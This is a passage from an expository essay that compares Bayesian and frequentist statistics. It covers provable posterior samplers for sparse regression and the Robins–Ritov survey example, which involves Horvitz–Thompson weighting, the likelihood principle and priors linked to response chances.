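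The difficulty is to compute them when the measurements mix all the coordinates together. *Provably Efficient Posterior Sampling for Sparse Linear Regression via Measure Decomposition* (2024) gives a fast method with a proof, but it needs the number of measurements to grow at least in proportion to the number of coordinates. Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Spike-and-Slab Posterior Sampling in High Dimensions*, gave the first provably fast samplers that work at any noise level and can use far fewer measurements than coordinates, provided the signal is sparse enough. Their method has four steps:

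1. Compute a frequentist estimate of the signal.
2. Keep the coordinates that are clearly above the noise, because almost every draw from the posterior will include them.
3. Propose a small set of further coordinates from a simpler distribution that treats them as nearly independent.
4. Accept or reject the proposal at random, with probabilities that correct for the simplification.

The second step relies on the fact that, if the signal comes from the prior, the true signal and a random draw from the posterior have the same distribution given the data. This links the two schools, because we can use a frequentist guarantee to locate the posterior without computing it. If a frequentist estimate is within a distance r of the truth 99% of the time, it is also within r of a posterior draw 99% of the time. Both happen together at least 98% of the time, and the draw is then within 2r of the truth.

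*Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Models of Variable Selection* (2026) speeds up this sampler by using a faster frequentist estimate in the first step. *High-Magnetization Sampling at Low Temperatures* (Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the frequentist start but replaces the later steps with a random walk. The walk repeatedly drops one coordinate from the current set and adds one, favoring those that make the set more probable. The paper proves that the walk converges quickly with far fewer measurements than before. A reviewer suggested a technique used in the proof, and the AI model GPT 5.6 Pro contributed a key step.

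| Method | Result | Measurements for 100 non-zero coordinates in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every set, no noise | Exact vector | 101 |
| Minimizing absolute values, no noise | Exact vector | 1,970 |
| 2024 sampler | Draws from the posterior | About a million |
| 2025 sampler | Draws from the posterior | 2.6 billion |
| 2026 sampler | Draws from the posterior | 450,000 |

The figures for the samplers ignore constant factors, and the constants stated in the 2026 theorem would raise its figure well above a million. The 2025 sampler has an advantage over the 2024 one only for signals much sparser than Steinhardt's.

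A Bayesian can solve Steinhardt's challenge as stated by using linear programming, because without noise the posterior puts all its probability on the vector that linear programming finds. The challenge still counts against the idea that approximating Bayes is routine. For the noisy version, even the newest guarantee requires at least 45 times as many measurements as Steinhardt supplied, and the samplers start from a frequentist estimate. This is a limit on what people have proved, and samplers may work with much less data in practice. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether fast sampling is possible with a number of measurements proportional to k ln d, where k of the d coordinates are non-zero. For Steinhardt's problem, k ln d is about 1,400.

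## Averaging a survey with known response chances

The sparse signal was hard to find because of computation. In the next problem the computation is easy and, unlike in the curve-fitting problem, the model is exactly right, so any trouble comes from the prior. The statisticians James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published the example in 1997, and Larry Wasserman popularized a simpler version in a 2004 textbook. *The trouble with Bayes (draft)* is by a self-described "hardcore Bayesian" who had dismissed other results against Bayes as mathematical pathologies but could not find a way to ignore this one.

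Suppose a national register records twenty yes-or-no facts about every person. These facts divide the population into 2^20 (about a million) groups, which we assume are equally large. A researcher wants to know what share of the population would answer yes to some question, and approaches 1,000 people at random. Hardly any two of them belong to the same group. Some don't respond, but the researcher knows each group's chance of responding, which is realistic if the researcher sets it. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) gives an example in which the answer is expensive to obtain, so the researcher decides whether to obtain it by tossing a coin whose bias depends on the person's recorded characteristics.

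In half of the groups, each person responds with chance 0.9, and 90% would say yes. In the other half, each person responds with chance 0.1, and 10% would say yes. The true share of people who would say yes is therefore 50%. Of the 500 people approached in the high-response groups, about 450 respond and 405 say yes. Of the 500 approached in the low-response groups, about 50 respond and 5 say yes. In total, about 410 of the 500 respondents say yes, or 82%.

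### Weighting the answers

The Horvitz–Thompson estimate, which dates from 1952, counts each yes as one divided by that person's response chance, and then divides the total by the number of people approached. Someone with a response chance of 0.1 stands in for ten people like them, nine of whom probably didn't respond. Here the estimate is

(405/0.9 + 5/0.1)/1,000 = (450 + 50)/1,000 = 0.50

The method is right on average for any set of opinions. If people in a group respond with probability p and say yes with probability θ, each person approached in that group adds 1/p to the total with probability pθ, so their average contribution is θ.

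*Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) gives the variance as the average of θ/p over the groups, minus the square of the true share, all divided by the number of people approached. In this survey θ/p is 1 in every group, so the variance is (1 − 0.25)/1,000 and the standard error is about 0.027. With these response chances, the standard error stays below 0.07 whatever opinions the groups hold.

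### How the response chances cancel

A Bayesian needs the likelihood of the data. Each person approached in a group with response chance p and yes-probability θ contributes one factor to it:

- pθ if they say yes
- p(1 − θ) if they say no
- 1 − p if they don't respond

The response chances are known, so the likelihood is a constant times a product of θ's and (1 − θ)'s from the respondents alone. The constant cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the posterior to add up to 1. So if the prior treats the groups' opinions as independent of their response chances, the posterior doesn't depend on those chances.

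This is an instance of the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence in the data about the unknown quantities is in the likelihood, and that likelihoods differing only by a constant factor provide the same evidence. *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples* (Berger, 2024) gives an example similar to that of the two medical researchers with different stopping plans. Two scientists both see 9 successes and 3 failures, but one had planned to run 12 trials and the other had planned to stop at the third failure. If each trial succeeds with probability θ, their likelihoods are 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ and 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³. These differ only by a constant factor, so under the principle both scientists have the same evidence about θ, even though their p-values for the hypothesis θ = 1/2 are about 7% and 3%.

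The principle became prominent in 1962, when Allan Birnbaum derived it from two other principles that almost every statistician then accepted. One was that conclusions should depend on the measuring instrument actually used, not on others that might have been used. The other was that a summary containing all the relevant information can replace the full data.

In the survey, however, ignoring the response chances can cause large errors. Suppose a second country has the same response chances, but every group there says yes 82% of the time, and in both countries the groups with high response chances are scattered at random through the register. In each country, half of the people respond and 82% of the respondents say yes, so someone who doesn't look at the response chances can't tell the two countries apart. But the true share is 0.50 in the first country and 0.82 in the second, so any method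 that ignores the response chances must be wrong by about 0.16 or more in at least one of them. Robins and Ritov proved a general theorem of this kind, and Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2014), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, give a short proof that also compares two indistinguishable cases.

### Pooled and separate groups

Two natural priors do not depend on the response chances, and they fail in different ways. One, similar to a prior Longhai Li proposed in 2010, assumes that the groups' yes-probabilities all vary around a common unknown average. With a uniform prior on that average, the estimate is (410 + 1)/(500 + 2), or about 0.82. The Bayesian's standard error is 0.017, so the true share of 0.50 is more than 18 standard errors away.

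The other prior gives each group its own yes-probability, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the others. A yes raises the expected yes-probability for that person's group from 1/2 to 2/3, and a no lowers it to 1/3. But about 999,500 groups have no respondents and stay at 1/2, so the estimate for the whole population is 0.50005. This is close to the truth only because the prior happened to average one half. If all 500 respondents had said yes, the estimate would have been 0.50008.

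Giving each group an independent uniform prior implies near certainty about the population, even though each prior expresses ignorance about its own group. The average of a million independent uniform numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.0003, so before the survey this Bayesian was nearly certain that the share was within 0.001 of one half. The 2012 preprint of *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* warns that choosing a prior for many unknowns can amount to assuming that their weighted averages are known.

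A Bayesian could assume that similar groups have similar opinions, which helps when only a few characteristics matter. Robins and Wasserman reply that with many characteristics, the respondents provide information about everyone else only if the Bayesian assumes extreme similarity, and that this assumption introduces a large bias of its own.

### Linking opinions to response chances

The economist Christopher Sims argued that a Bayesian should not treat opinions and response chances as unrelated. Doing so amounts to being sure that the main possible source of bias is absent, so it doesn't express ignorance. In one of his proposals, as Datta and Polson describe it, the analyst divides the range of response chances into segments and gives each segment its own average opinion.

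The example has only two response chances, so two averages are enough. With a uniform prior on each, the estimates are 406/452 = 0.898 for the groups that respond easily and 6/52 = 0.115 for the others. Each type of group makes up half of the population, so the overall estimate is 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.023.

| Method | First country (true share 0.50) | Second country (true share 0.82) |
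|---|---|---|
| Bayes, groups pooled | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Bayes, groups independent | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Bayes, one average per response chance | 0.51 | 0.81 |

The repair also works when every group has a different response chance. People in a narrow segment are about equally likely to respond, so the respondents are nearly a fair sample of that segment. If the chances in a segment run from 0.40 to 0.41, unequal response can shift its average by at most about 0.006, whatever the opinions are. The analyst still needs enough respondents in each segment.

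### "Why bother?"

Robins and Wasserman agree that priors linked to the response chances can work. They object that the analyst has chosen the prior to make the answer behave as a frequentist wants, which they call "frequentist pursuit." They write of this practice, "There is nothing wrong with it, but why bother?", since someone who wants good frequentist properties could simply use the frequentist estimate. Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, calls priors chosen this way "frequentist inference in Bayesian clothing." *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* makes the same point more generally. Steinhardt writes that many frequentist methods match Bayes under some prior, but that it was the frequentist who explained how to pick that prior.

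The objection fits some priors very well. Ritov and colleagues construct one in which a group's expected yes-probability is

e^(τ/p)/(1 + e^(τ/p))

where p is the group's response chance and τ is a single unknown number. Fitting τ to the data gives almost exactly the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. In the first country the best fit is τ = 0, which makes the expected yes-probability 50% in every group. The overall share is right, but the figures for the two kinds of group should be 90% and 10%. Ritov and colleagues warn that such a prior solves one problem at the cost of others, since the analyst is stuck with the same posterior for every later question. Nobody would hold this prior as a belief about the population.

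The prior with separate averages, by contrast, allows for the possibility that people who respond easily think differently from people who don't, which is a common worry about surveys. It also gives good estimates for both kinds of group. But Robins and Ritov showed that, under certain conditions, a true subjective Bayesian's prior would not link people's opinions to their response chances. Once the Bayesian has asked whoever set the chances what they believe about people's opinions, the chances provide no further information about those opinions. Ritov and colleagues give the example of a statistician who wants to know how many students are firstborn children and specifies a prior from the list of sampled students. If the university then reveals how likely it was to sample each student, the statistician seems to have no reason to change that prior.

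*In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) gives a reason that doesn't rely on frequentist guarantees. It examines what unrelated priors imply about selection bias, the gap between the respondents' average and the true average. In the first country this gap is 0.32. If the analyst's prior draws each group's yes-probability independently, with the same spread as the real ones, the gap has mean zero and standard deviation 0.32 divided by the square root of the number of groups. With a million groups the standard deviation is about 0.0003, so the actual gap is a thousand standard deviations from the prior mean.

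If the register held only ten facts about each person, there would be 1,024 groups and the standard deviation would be 0.01. Recording ten more facts about each person therefore makes the analyst 32 times as sure that the respondents are representative. Linero objects that measuring more characteristics shouldn't change anyone's beliefs about the bias. The objection seems a good answer to the charge of frequentist pursuit, because a Bayesian who thinks selection bias is possible misstates their beliefs by using an unlinked prior. The statistician who surveys the students may not worry about selection bias, but few pollsters are in that position.

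Linero also tested linked priors in simulations that estimated a treatment's effect from 200 people with 1,000 characteristics each. With moderate selection bias, the unlinked prior's 95% intervals contained the true effect 12% of the time, and with strong bias they contained it in none of 200 runs. A linked prior's intervals contained it 95% and 96% of the time, respectively. Without selection bias, the unlinked prior had the smaller typical error, 0.08 against 0.11. Linero acknowledges that no general method yet exists for deriving such corrections.

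*On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022), a blog post that defends Bayes, tries to keep the unlinked prior. It computes a posterior for each group, then uses the known response chances to predict what repeated surveys would find. This gives nearly the Horvitz–Thompson formula, but when most groups have at most one respondent, the match requires a very wide prior. In the post's model, a prior with the same variance as a single answer would halve the estimate. The estimate also isn't the posterior mean of the population average, so it isn't what a Bayesian with this prior expects the average to be.

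### How far the example counts against Bayes

The example shows that an analyst who puts a standard, spread-out prior on a great many unknowns cannot rely on the data to correct it. It also shows that an analyst with the correct likelihood still needs to consider how the data were collected. It does not refute the likelihood principle, because the principle concerns what the data add to the prior, and a Bayesian with a linked prior still obeys it. Wasserman writes in his textbook that Bayesians are "slaves to the likelihood function," but they can use the response chances when choosing the prior.

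Opinions and response chances can be related in practice. The blog post gives the example that older people may like something more than younger people do, and also be more likely to pick up when a pollster calls. Ritov and colleagues show that unrelated things can also be correlated by chance. They randomly picked two images from a small collection, one of a spine and one of a simulated jet of fluid. They added noise to one image and used the other as weights for summing its pixels. A Bayesian method reduced the noisy image's mean squared error by 65%. But the weighted sum calculated from the cleaned image had a typical error of 19, compared with 1 for the sum calculated from the noisy pixels. The small errors in the cleaned pixels followed a pattern similar to the weights, so they added up instead of canceling.

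Ritov and colleagues prove a result in favor of Bayesian methods. If some estimator converges to the truth at the usual rate, uniformly over all the possibilities, the Bayesian estimator does too, except on a set of possibilities to which the prior gives probability zero. A Bayesian who trusts the prior will therefore expect the estimator to converge at that rate. But when there are very many unknowns, that set can be large and include cases that other people consider quite likely.

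The example also doesn't show that weighting is always best. Horvitz–Thompson estimates can exceed 100%, and being right on average is a weak reason to use them, as Berger explains with a story by the statistician Debabrata Basu. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of his 50 elephants by weighing Sambo, who is of average size, and multiplying by 50. His statistician insists on choosing the elephant at random, with probability 99/100 for Sambo and 1/4,900 for each of the others. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total is then correct on average, but absurd whichever elephant is chosen. If Sambo is chosen and weighs 5 tons, the estimate for the whole herd is 5.05 tons. If Jumbo is chosen and weighs 6 tons, it is 29,400 tons.

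Less extreme versions of this problem occur in surveys. In the second country, where respondents are representative, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate has a standard error of 0.062, compared with 0.029 for separate averages and 0.017 for pooling. Frequentists also have weighted estimators that are better than Horvitz–Thompson, and Robins and Wasserman recommend one that also uses the other recorded characteristics. Datta and Polson simulated surveys of 100 people from 1,000 groups, with response chances from 0.01 to 0.99 that were unrelated to opinions. When the groups' probabilities of answering yes ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the pooled Bayesian estimate had about a fifth of the mean squared error of Horvitz–Thompson. When they made opinions depend on response chances, the pooled estimate became biased, and the most accurate of the four methods compared grouped people by response chance before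 weighting their answers.
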